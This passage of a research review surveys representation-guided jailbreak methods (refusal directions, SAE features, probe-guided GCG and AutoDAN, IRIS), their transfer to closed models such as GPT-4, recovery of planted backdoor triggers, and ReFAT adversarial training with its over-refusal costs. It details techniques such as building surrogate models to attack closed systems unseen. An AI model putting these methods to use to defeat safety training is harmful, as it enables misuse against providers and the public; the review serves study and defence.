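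Whether EPO beats GCG also depends on the fluency filter. With the filter, most of GCG's text fell outside the range, and EPO won on 92.4% of features. Cardoso and colleagues compared the same methods without a fluency filter on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, and GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of them. This was partly because their version of GCG ran six independent searches and kept the best result, while EPO's candidates tended to be variations of one prompt. BEAST, which uses no gradients, did about as well as EPO.

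Cardoso and colleagues also tested how well the gradient predicts useful swaps. Swaps with the best gradient estimates were only slightly more common than lower-ranked swaps among those that raised the activation, but they included a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Their method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts with a search like BEAST's, then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps to which the model assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features.

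Fluency may not matter much when the purpose is to understand a feature, though it does matter to an attacker whose prompts have to pass a perplexity filter. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG didn't raise the ratings, but prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish.

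### Editing stories

GPT-4o did best on the stories. Among text within the fluency range, GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. None of GCG's sentences fell within the range.

This reversal makes sense because GPT-4o knew the target word, and anyone who understands the story can think of a sentence that makes "injured" more likely than "triumphant". GPT-4o therefore needs little information from the activations. But for an obscure SAE feature, the activations may be the only source of the relevant information.

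GPT-4o also had more chances to win, because the win rates compare each method's best sentence for a story and GPT-4o had 2,639 sentences within the fluency range, against 374 for EPO. On average, GPT-4o's sentences raised the logit difference by 2.41 and EPO's by 1.80, which multiplies the odds of the target word over the original one by about 11 and 6 respectively. These averages are closer than one would expect from the win rates. Having more sentences may also explain why EPO-Assist, with 1,597, beat EPO on 68.8% of stories although its average was slightly lower.

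Some solutions were not what Graham and colleagues intended. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it "sound". The target word is "rash", meaning hasty. EPO replaced the middle sentence with a nearly meaningless one that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The score measured only the probability of the word, regardless of which sense the text suggested.

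The most common shortcut was simply to put the target word into the sentence. Graham and colleagues read the results for 20 stories and found this in eight of them for EPO, eight for GCG and two for EPO-Assist. Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did for "dog", would prevent this. Double meanings are harder to rule out, because an automatic check would have to recognise which sense of the word the story needs.

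### Recovering planted triggers

Finding the planted triggers was much harder. Three of the models give wrong answers when the prompt contains a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The one-word password appeared in 5.1% of EPO's prompts and 2.5% of GCG's. Graham and colleagues checked about 50 prompts per method, so the difference is one or two prompts. Neither method found either of the longer passwords.

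A search that changes one token at a time needs a score that improves with partial progress. If one token of a two-token password has no effect on the model's answers, a search guided by those answers can find the pair only by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs.

Another model gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. When asked to pick the odd one out from three real triggers and one of EPO's attempts, GPT-4o chose EPO's every time. A third kind of trigger was news from after a certain date. EPO's prompts averaged 1.1 and GCG's averaged 0 on a 0-to-10 scale of resemblance to a recent headline, although a few of EPO's prompts mentioned recent events.

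EPO sometimes found prompts that made the model give the wrong answers without the trigger. A prompt might include a new question before the original one, or an instruction to list the alphabet. These prompts changed the output but revealed nothing about what the developers had planted. The published results include no GPT-4o baseline for the triggers, so they don't show whether gradients helped more than asking a capable model to guess.

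Another experiment gives better support for using activations. Graham and colleagues suspected that output probabilities were too indirect a target, so they trained a linear probe to detect the auditing trigger and ran EPO with the probe's direction as the score. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which the search was supposed to find. The experiment shows that a good internal target can make the search work, but it doesn't show how to get one without already knowing the trigger.

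SAE features might fill that gap, because training an SAE doesn't require labelled triggers. A defender could search for text that activates each suspicious feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. ContextBench doesn't test this. Its SAE tasks include features related to refusal, but they measure only activation and fluency, and its trigger tasks don't use SAE features.

### SAE features and safety behaviour

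In an appendix, Winninger and colleagues used SSR to search for text that would activate one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small, which earlier work had linked to firearms. About one run in five produced recognisable words such as "handguns" and "weapon". The trial is feature visualisation rather than an attack, because GPT-2 Small has no safety training and they didn't test whether its behaviour changed.

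Most of the failed runs got stuck at zero activation. When a feature's activation is exactly zero, small changes to the prompt don't move it, and the gradient can't guide the search. A probe or a refusal direction doesn't have this problem because its score varies everywhere. Suppressing a refusal feature should be easier than activating a dormant one because the feature would already be active at the start, but the trial didn't test this.

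The method in Shu, Kosuga and colleagues' *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) is closer to an attack, although it doesn't search for text that activates a feature. They averaged each SAE feature over prompts that had already worked as attacks and marked the features with the largest averages. While Llama-2-7B processed a new request, they increased the marked features and decoded the result back into activations. They then turned each activation into a token with a similar vector and sent the text to another model, Qwen3-32B.

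Success rose from 10% for plain requests to 29% with the best layer. Shu and colleagues used the same requests to identify the best layer and to measure its success, so the 29% may be somewhat too high. More importantly, the main experiments have no control that increases random features. This matters because converting to the nearest tokens, which destroyed the intended effect in Akar's experiments, also changes a request's wording, and that alone might get past some refusals.

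The judge's scores are another reason for doubt. The judge rated each reply's safety from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.7 counted as a successful attack. When Shu and colleagues combined their method with an existing attack called DRA, the success rate rose from 73% to 79%, but the replies also became safer on average, with the average score rising from 0.31 to 0.46. Combining it with the adaptive attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues gave a more consistent result, with the success rate rising from 77% to 95% and the average score falling. But without the random-feature control, we can't credit even this gain to the chosen features.

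Other evidence concerns which features adversarial prompts activate. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly tested SAEs as a defence, by passing a model's activations through one while it runs. They also compared the most active features of different adversarial suffixes, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

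If two suffixes each have ten top features and share five of them, their Jaccard index is 5/15, or about 0.33. Saiyed and colleagues measured an average index of 0.36 between pairs of adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between those suffixes and random text.

Adversarial suffixes therefore share features that random text lacks, and these would be natural targets for a search. But these features might represent the odd style of optimised text rather than anything that weakens refusal. Suffixes optimised for a harmless purpose, or adversarial suffixes that failed, would be a better comparison than random text.

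*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that 46% of nearly 10,000 adversarial prompts for Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, and that the successful prompts activated more SAE features at the last token than the failed ones. This is only a correlation. Unusual or elaborate prompts might activate more features and also be more likely to work, even if the number of features has no effect on success.

Searching for prompts that suppress refusal also requires choosing the right feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for refusal features in two Qwen3 models by recording which features are active while the models refuse. Such features are useful for interventions inside the model, but one that becomes active only after the refusal has begun may be a poor guide for a prompt search, which needs a signal at the end of the prompt.

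None of these studies searched for text that lowers a refusal feature's activation in a chat model and then checked the replies. A convincing experiment would start with a feature that is active before the reply and that reduces refusal when switched off. It would compare searches targeting that feature, random features from the same layer, and the ordinary refusal direction, using a classifier to judge the replies from all three.

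## Whether the prompts work on other models

Representation-guided search needs a model's weights, so it can threaten a closed model only if prompts found on another model also work on the closed one. A prompt tuned to one model's activations should fail on other models if each model encodes refusal in its own way. But if models trained on similar text come to represent it similarly, a prompt that weakens refusal in one model should weaken it in others too.

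The evidence gives some support to the idea that models share representations. In the most direct comparison, from 2025, adding a refusal term to the loss improved transfer to all four OpenAI models in the main test. But readable handwritten material helped more than the refusal term on two of them, and all four models are now old.

### Editing activations and finding text

Direct edits to activations mostly don't transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and reads its output off with weights $w$. A second network computes the same output but stores the representation differently, through an invertible matrix $Q$:

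$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

Any change to the input affects both networks equally, but adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most damaging edit to the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/H$. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1/64 as large and is as likely to help as to harm.

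In the lemon cake example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second model stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn, so its refusal direction is (−0.8, 0.6).

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | (3, 4), score 5 | (−4, 3), score 5 |
| Edit A to the wording | (2, 1), score 2 | (−1, 2), score 2 |
| Adding (−3, −4) to the activation | (0, 0), score 0 | (−7, −1), score 5 |

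The direct edit removes refusal in the first model but has no effect on the second. Edit A works equally well in both, though the searcher found it by reading only the first model's activations. The proof therefore doesn't imply that prompts from a representation-guided search will fail to transfer. But real models don't compute identical functions, so a search might still find wording that exploits a peculiarity of one model.

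Gupta and colleagues' results fit this distinction. They optimised soft tokens, like those in Akar's experiments, and found they rarely worked on other language models with activations of the same size. They also optimised ordinary GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so text attacks can transfer, but not reliably.

### An acceptance direction on Llama-2

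An early test of the first prediction came from Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They ran a model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and kept the two directions along which the last-layer activations varied most. Their search then maximised

$$\big[g(h(x)) - g(h(x_0))\big]\cdot e_a$$

where $x_0$ is the original request, $g$ keeps only those two directions, and $e_a$ points from the centre of the harmful prompts to the centre of the harmless ones. They call $e_a$ the acceptance direction.

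With this objective in GCG's search, the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 41.0% to 69.4% of 520 AdvBench requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. This gain is much clearer than those Cakar and colleagues or Akar found with activation-based losses. One reason may be that the classifier was run during the search, which stopped at the first success, before the suffix could drift off topic. Early stopping also helped plain GCG, which succeeded on 60 of 100 requests to Llama-3-8B with it and on 10 without it.

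Lin and colleagues then sent the prompts for the first 100 requests to six other models. Each figure is the percentage of those 100 prompts that succeeded.

| Search on Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GCG with acceptance direction | 24 | 1 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 7 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
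| AutoDAN with acceptance direction | 2 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The drop from 30% to 24% on GPT-3.5 and the rise from 8% to 15% on Vicuna could be due to chance. Across all six models, GCG's prompts succeeded 43 times in 600 and the new objective's 51 times. The new objective therefore made little difference to transfer, although it nearly doubled the number of these prompts that worked on Llama-2-7B itself, from 40 to 75.

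Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model understands harmfulness in its own way. They also point out that when GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts found using activations, the number that worked on Llama-2-7B fell from 75 to 5. Paraphrasing also cut plain GCG's successes from 40 to 1, and plain GCG's prompts transferred just as badly. Both kinds of prompt were fragile, and the results don't show that using activations made them more so.

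### Which models share weaknesses

The case for shared representations comes from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) and its first version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). Angell and colleagues compared which prompts have similar activations within each model. Comparing activations directly between models would fail because two models can store the same information in different coordinates.

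They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others with the nearest activations. They measured the similarity of two models as the Jaccard index of their sets of neighbour pairs, which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure largely independent of how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts work across 20 open models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and drew ten replies to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average score of its replies, and it counted as successful on the target model if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

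The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues read the activations four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

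They also tried to increase similarity by training a student model to imitate a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the teacher, as did new GCG suffixes optimised on the student.

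This intervention supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped their suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5. Attackers can also use it to prepare a surrogate for a closed model without sending the closed model any harmful requests.

Similarity may not be the whole cause, because imitating the teacher changes the student's outputs as well as its representations. The comparison also includes only prompts above a certain strength on the student. If the added refusals made the student harder to break, only more powerful prompts would meet that threshold, and they might transfer better anyway. A student trained in the same way on a third model's replies would be a useful control.

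According to the published abstract, prompts that give the model a persona transfer far more often than requests written in cipher. This suggests that natural-language prompts rely on what models share. But the 33 strategies were not representation-guided searches, so the result doesn't show that lowering a refusal score in one model produces prompts that work on another.

### The push away from refusal

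Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, connect transfer to the refusal direction. They used GCG with its ordinary loss to produce 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, then measured what the suffixes did to the activations. If $h(x)$ is the activation for the plain request and $h(x,s)$ the activation with suffix $s$ added, the push is

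$$\Delta = \hat r\cdot h(x) - \hat r\cdot h(x,s)$$

They also measured the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. In the lemon cake example, edit A lowers the score from 5 to 2, so its push is 3. Its orthogonal shift is 1.

A logistic regression then estimated how each measurement relates to success. Each effect below is the change in the log-odds of success when that measurement rises by one standard deviation. In the first four rows, the suffix was tested on the same model it was optimised on, but with a different request.

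| Model | Push | Plain request's alignment with refusal | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B suffixes on Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.53 |

The push is the strongest predictor in every row except Vicuna's. Its effect ranges from 1.06, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, to 3.61, which multiplies them by about 37. The similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. The success labels are reliable by the standards of this literature, since a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

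Most of this evidence concerns universal suffixes rather than transfer between models. Only the last row involves two models. In that row, the push multiplies the odds of success by 3.8, which would raise a 10% chance to about 30%. In the opposite direction, from Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that no effect was significant. Ball and colleagues appear to have measured the push inside the target model. If so, the push helps explain why a suffix works on that model, but an attacker couldn't measure it on a closed model.

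### A good predictor can be a poor target

Ball and colleagues' regression describes suffixes from a search optimised to elicit a chosen reply. Among those suffixes, the ones that push hard against refusal tend to work. A search that maximises the push will produce different suffixes, including some that achieve a large push by changing the subject, as in the lemon tea example. Such suffixes are rare in a search that rewards a chosen reply, so they hardly affect the correlation, but a search guided by the push alone does not penalise them.

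Ball and colleagues therefore ran two interventions. In the first, they had a model rephrase the harmful requests and checked whether versions less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so alignment accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation.

They then added a reward for the push to GCG's loss and ran the search on Llama-3.2-1B. Without the reward, suffixes succeeded in 1.38% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request. Of the six weights they tried for the reward, the best raised this to 2.14% and two lowered it. A similar reward for the orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 combinations at its best weight and lowered it to 0.1% at its largest.

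These gains are small given how well the push predicts success, and choosing the best of six weights on the same data probably exaggerates them. The decline at some weights would make sense if a search can increase the push without making the attack work. Ball and colleagues tested these suffixes only on the model that produced them, so the intervention doesn't show whether optimising the push improves transfer to another model.

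### A probe-guided attack on GPT-4

Like Lin and colleagues, two other groups optimised an internal signal and then tested the prompts on closed models. The earlier attack is from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, here one that separates harmful instructions from safe ones. Two years before Mechanistic AutoDAN, Xu and colleagues used such a probe to score candidates in AutoDAN's genetic search, which minimised

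$$p_{\text{harmful}}\big(h(x,s)\big)\;\lVert h(x,s) - h(x)\rVert$$

where $s$ is now the whole attack prompt and $h$ the last-layer activation. The first factor makes the request look harmless, and the second limits how much else changes. Multiplying them has an odd consequence. A prompt that left the activation unchanged would score a perfect zero, however harmful it looked to the probe. The search probably avoids this because AutoDAN starts from long templates that change the activation a good deal.

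Xu and colleagues optimised prompts on two Llama-2 models and sent them to GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of 50 requests in each set that drew an answer GPT-4 judged useful.

| Source model and search | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 2 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 26 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B, probe-guided | 52 | 20 |
| Llama-2-13B, GCG | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B, AutoDAN | 24 | 16 |
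| Llama-2-13B, probe-guided | 60 | 22 |

On AdvBench, the probe at least doubled AutoDAN's success rate with both source models. On StrongREJECT, it added one success in 50 with the smaller source model and three with the larger one. The probe was trained partly on AdvBench requests that weren't in the test, so it may have suited that set better. Many replies were also poor. On AdvBench, 68% of replies to the smaller model's probe-guided prompts were repetitive, inconsistent or vague.

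### Suppressing refusal while asking for a reply

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, tried the combination missing from Cakar and colleagues' and Akar's experiments, a chosen reply plus a penalty on refusal. Their loss is

$$\mathcal L = -(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid x, s) + \beta\sum_{h}\big(\hat r\cdot h\big)^2$$

The sum covers the activations at the last input token throughout the model, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The target $y$ is the reply the model gives when the researchers erase its refusal direction, rather than a stock opening. They call the method IRIS, a name also used for an unrelated attack in which GPT-4 explains its own refusals.

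On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2% of 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard 2. Adding the refusal penalty while keeping the stock opening as the target raised this to 50%. Further tuning and using the model's own reply as the target raised it to 58%. The baseline is low partly because of how the search ran, given how much early stopping raised GCG's success in Lin and colleagues' tests, but the gain is still far larger than the one Ball and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues also tried identifying the safety features with an SAE instead of the refusal direction, and the resulting attacks were consistently weaker.

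The transfer tests used the best of 50 suffixes, each optimised on Llama-3 for a different request. The table gives that suffix's success rate on 50 held-out requests. The last two columns show results for open models with circuit-breaker training.

| Search | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3, defended | Mistral, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 2% | 0% | 20% | – | – |
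| GCG with refusal penalty | 22% | 22% | 30% | 86% | 74% | 90% |
| AutoDAN | 56% | 60% | 14% | 72% | 34% | 70% |
| AutoDAN with refusal penalty | 76% | 86% | 52% | 90% | 46% | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues' probe | 60% | 70% | 54% | 72% | 10% | 66% |

The refusal penalty improved transfer to all four OpenAI models with both searches, by 18 to 66 percentage points. This is the best evidence that optimising an internal signal can help on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The probe helped less consistently. It beat AutoDAN by 40 points on GPT-4, matched it on GPT-3.5, and did much worse than it on the defended Llama-3.

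The prompts' wording also affected how often they worked. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN's readable text alone succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% for GCG's garbled suffixes optimised with the refusal penalty. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, with 14% for AutoDAN and 30% for GCG with the penalty.

Each figure describes a single suffix, so it depends partly on luck. When Huang and colleagues repeated GCG with ten random seeds, the number of requests each suffix worked on varied considerably. Choosing the best suffix also had a large effect without any internal signal. With plain GCG, the best transfer rate to Vicuna was 50% when each request had its own suffix and 94% when they used the best single suffix for every request. In these experiments on open models, they picked that suffix by its success on the target. Doing the same on a closed model would take 2,500 queries (50 suffixes on 50 requests),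 which amounts to adding a black-box search at the end.

Three choices may explain why Lin and colleagues found no benefit. They replaced GCG's loss instead of adding to it, stopped each search as soon as one reply counted as a success, and didn't select the best of many suffixes. Stopping early may matter because Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, and a prompt that has only just succeeded may not be strong. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time.

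Later results with small models are mixed. Akar found that refusal suffixes matched to a steering vector rarely worked on related models, while some of the probe-guided prompts from Collu and colleagues transferred better than AutoDAN's.

### Newer targets and the black-box alternative

Huang and colleagues' best suffix succeeded on 66% of AdvBench requests against o3-mini, the newest OpenAI model they attacked. OpenAI has since replaced all these models, and none of the representation-guided attacks described here has a published result on GPT-5 or anything later.

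*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) gives some idea of how hard newer models are to attack by transfer. It reports success rates on GPT-5 from 1.67% to 18.67%, depending on how many tokens the search adds to the prompt at a time. The paper attributes the higher rates to more coherent wording. This is consistent with readable prompts working better on GPT-4o, but it isn't evidence for or against using a refusal direction.

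Transfer can also fail between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version of it fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. However, *One Leak Away* (2025) used probes on a pretrained model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions that the probes had not encountered. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 75% of the predictions were correct. An attacker who knows which open model a company fine-tuned may therefore be able to choose prompts that are more likely to work.

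Black-box searches such as PAIR and TAP don't need prompts to transfer from a surrogate model, because they adjust each prompt using the target's own replies. TAP succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 52% and 60% for Xu and colleagues' transferred prompts on AdvBench, although the judges differed. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same current model with the same judge and number of queries.

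One advantage of a transferred prompt is that the failed attempts during the search never reach the provider. An attacker can also easily combine the approaches by starting a black-box search from a transferred prompt.

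## Training a model against its own refusal direction

Developers can use attacks on their own models to make them harder to break. In adversarial training, each step includes a search for inputs that defeat the current model, and the model then learns to respond to them correctly. For refusals, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

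where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $\delta$ the attacker's change to the request, and $\mathcal L$ the negative log-probability of the refusal. The inner maximum is an attack. The training has to keep repeating it because each update to the weights changes which inputs work.

R2D2 runs a text search, GCG, during training and needs about 2,566 forward passes per step, according to *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training needs one. Two methods that need less compute perturb vectors instead of words, so gradient descent can adjust the perturbations directly. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the token vectors at the model's input, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the model. Each needs 11 forward passes per step and 11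 backward passes, which compute gradients.

Yu and colleagues skip the search. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. ("Refusal feature" is their name for the refusal direction and has nothing to do with SAE features.)

### A shift that four attacks share

This shortcut makes sense only if removing the direction resembles what real attacks do. To find out, Yu and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreak templates, and kept the prompts that worked. For each attack $\mathcal A$, they averaged the change in activation at the last token of the user's message:

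$$r_{\mathcal A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[h^{(l)}\big(\mathcal A(x)\big) - h^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

All four attacks shifted the activations against the refusal direction, except in the earliest layers. The shifts aligned much more strongly with this direction than with a control direction computed from two random groups of prompts. GCG's garbled suffixes and PAIR's fluent rewrites therefore have similar effects inside the model, although the two searches have little in common.

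The comparison covers only prompts that worked, so it doesn't show whether failed attacks produce a smaller shift. For GCG suffixes, Ball and colleagues found in a regression that those causing a larger shift away from refusal succeeded more often.

Yu and colleagues then undid the shift. While the model processed a successful attack prompt, they reset the component along the refusal direction to $c$, its average value for the original harmful requests:

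$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r$$

The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply. The edit barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so damage to the models doesn't explain the drop. However, Arditi and colleagues had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might also block attacks that don't work by suppressing it.

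Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible change to the activations. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length by their effect on the model's preference between refusing and complying. Directions from the last few layers came close to the worst case. But most random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on refusal, so the test is easy to pass. A vector found by gradient descent, as in LAT, would be a better comparison.

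### Learning to refuse without the direction

ReFAT minimises

$$\mathcal L = -p\,\mathbb E\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H-R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb E\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u,\, H)\big]$$

Here $H$ stands for the activations at all layers and $R$ for the refusal direction at each layer, not normalized. The first two terms train the model to refuse harmful requests, with the refusal direction removed in a fraction $p$ of cases (half in the main experiments). The third term trains it to give helpful answers $y_u$ to harmless requests $x_u$.

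Subtracting $R$ moves a typical harmful request to where a typical harmless one would be, but the model is still trained to refuse it. In the lemon cake example, suppose forbidden requests score 5 on average and permitted ones score 1. Then $R$ is (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it moves the request from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.

A model with only two numbers per activation might have nothing left to base that refusal on, but a real model has thousands of other dimensions that may carry evidence of harm, and the training encourages it to use them. ReFAT doesn't control which ones it uses, so refusal might move to another direction that an attacker could also find and suppress.

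The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps from 64 prompts. On average, a ReFAT training step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. They report that ReFAT takes 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that figure matches forward passes alone. Counting forward and backward passes, R2D2 takes 2,572 per step and ReFAT takes 2.5, which is about 1,000 times fewer. ReFAT takes about nine times fewer passes than CAT and LAT. After training, the model runs without any edits to its activations.

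### Robustness by type of attack

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests and tested the models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three classifier judges. "Refusal examples" means training on the same data without removing the refusal direction, and "ablation" means removing it from the finished model.

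| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Refusal examples | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
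| Refusal examples | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Refusal examples | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

ReFAT's largest lead is on ablation, the attack it trains against. The GCG and PAIR results are better evidence of general robustness, because the training included neither attack. When Llama was trained on the same refusals without removing the refusal direction, GCG succeeded 28.3% of the time and PAIR 29.1%. Removing the direction during training cut these rates to 13.3% and 11.5%.

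These results also count against the idea that training only moved refusal elsewhere in the model's representations. Neither GCG nor PAIR depends on where refusal is represented, so if the new mechanism were as easy to suppress as the old one, both should have kept working about as well as before.

ReFAT isn't clearly better than the other methods against GCG, since LAT and CAT both had lower attack success rates on Llama. ReFAT had the lowest rate against PAIR on all three models, but the attacker model was again the modest Mixtral-8x7B. Yu and colleagues also tuned ReFAT on a small set of requests while using the published settings for CAT, and they tested LAT only on an existing Llama model.

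Some GCG suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama. In two published examples, the suffix led the model to answer in Italian or in casual slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction covers such cases poorly because they computed it from a narrower range of language, and they recommend using more varied prompts.

### Usefulness and over-refusal

ReFAT had little effect on general ability. Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10. The other two models' scores changed no more than Llama's.

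Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama complied with 97.2% of them before ReFAT and 97.6% after. Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same rate as after training with refusal examples alone. But the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so the models had been trained on this kind of question. The models refused at most six of 5,700 MMLU questions, but few MMLU questions sound dangerous.

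A later study found a much larger increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, applied a version of ReFAT to Llama-3.2-1B, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 7.8% to 23.8%. On a separate set that included many harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, refusals rose from 35.0% to 54.0%.

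Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Merchan and colleagues used a smaller model, about a ninth as many training prompts, and no XSTest examples in training. They also updated all the weights, while Yu and colleagues used LoRA. In a smaller controlled experiment, a model trained only on refusals and ordinary answers refused 15.6% of harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction during training raised this to 27.2%, so the removal accounts for some of the unnecessary refusals in this set-up.

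*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes the refusal direction at random during training and finds that removing it too often causes excessive refusals, while removing it too rarely leaves the model easier to attack.

### Looking for where refusal went

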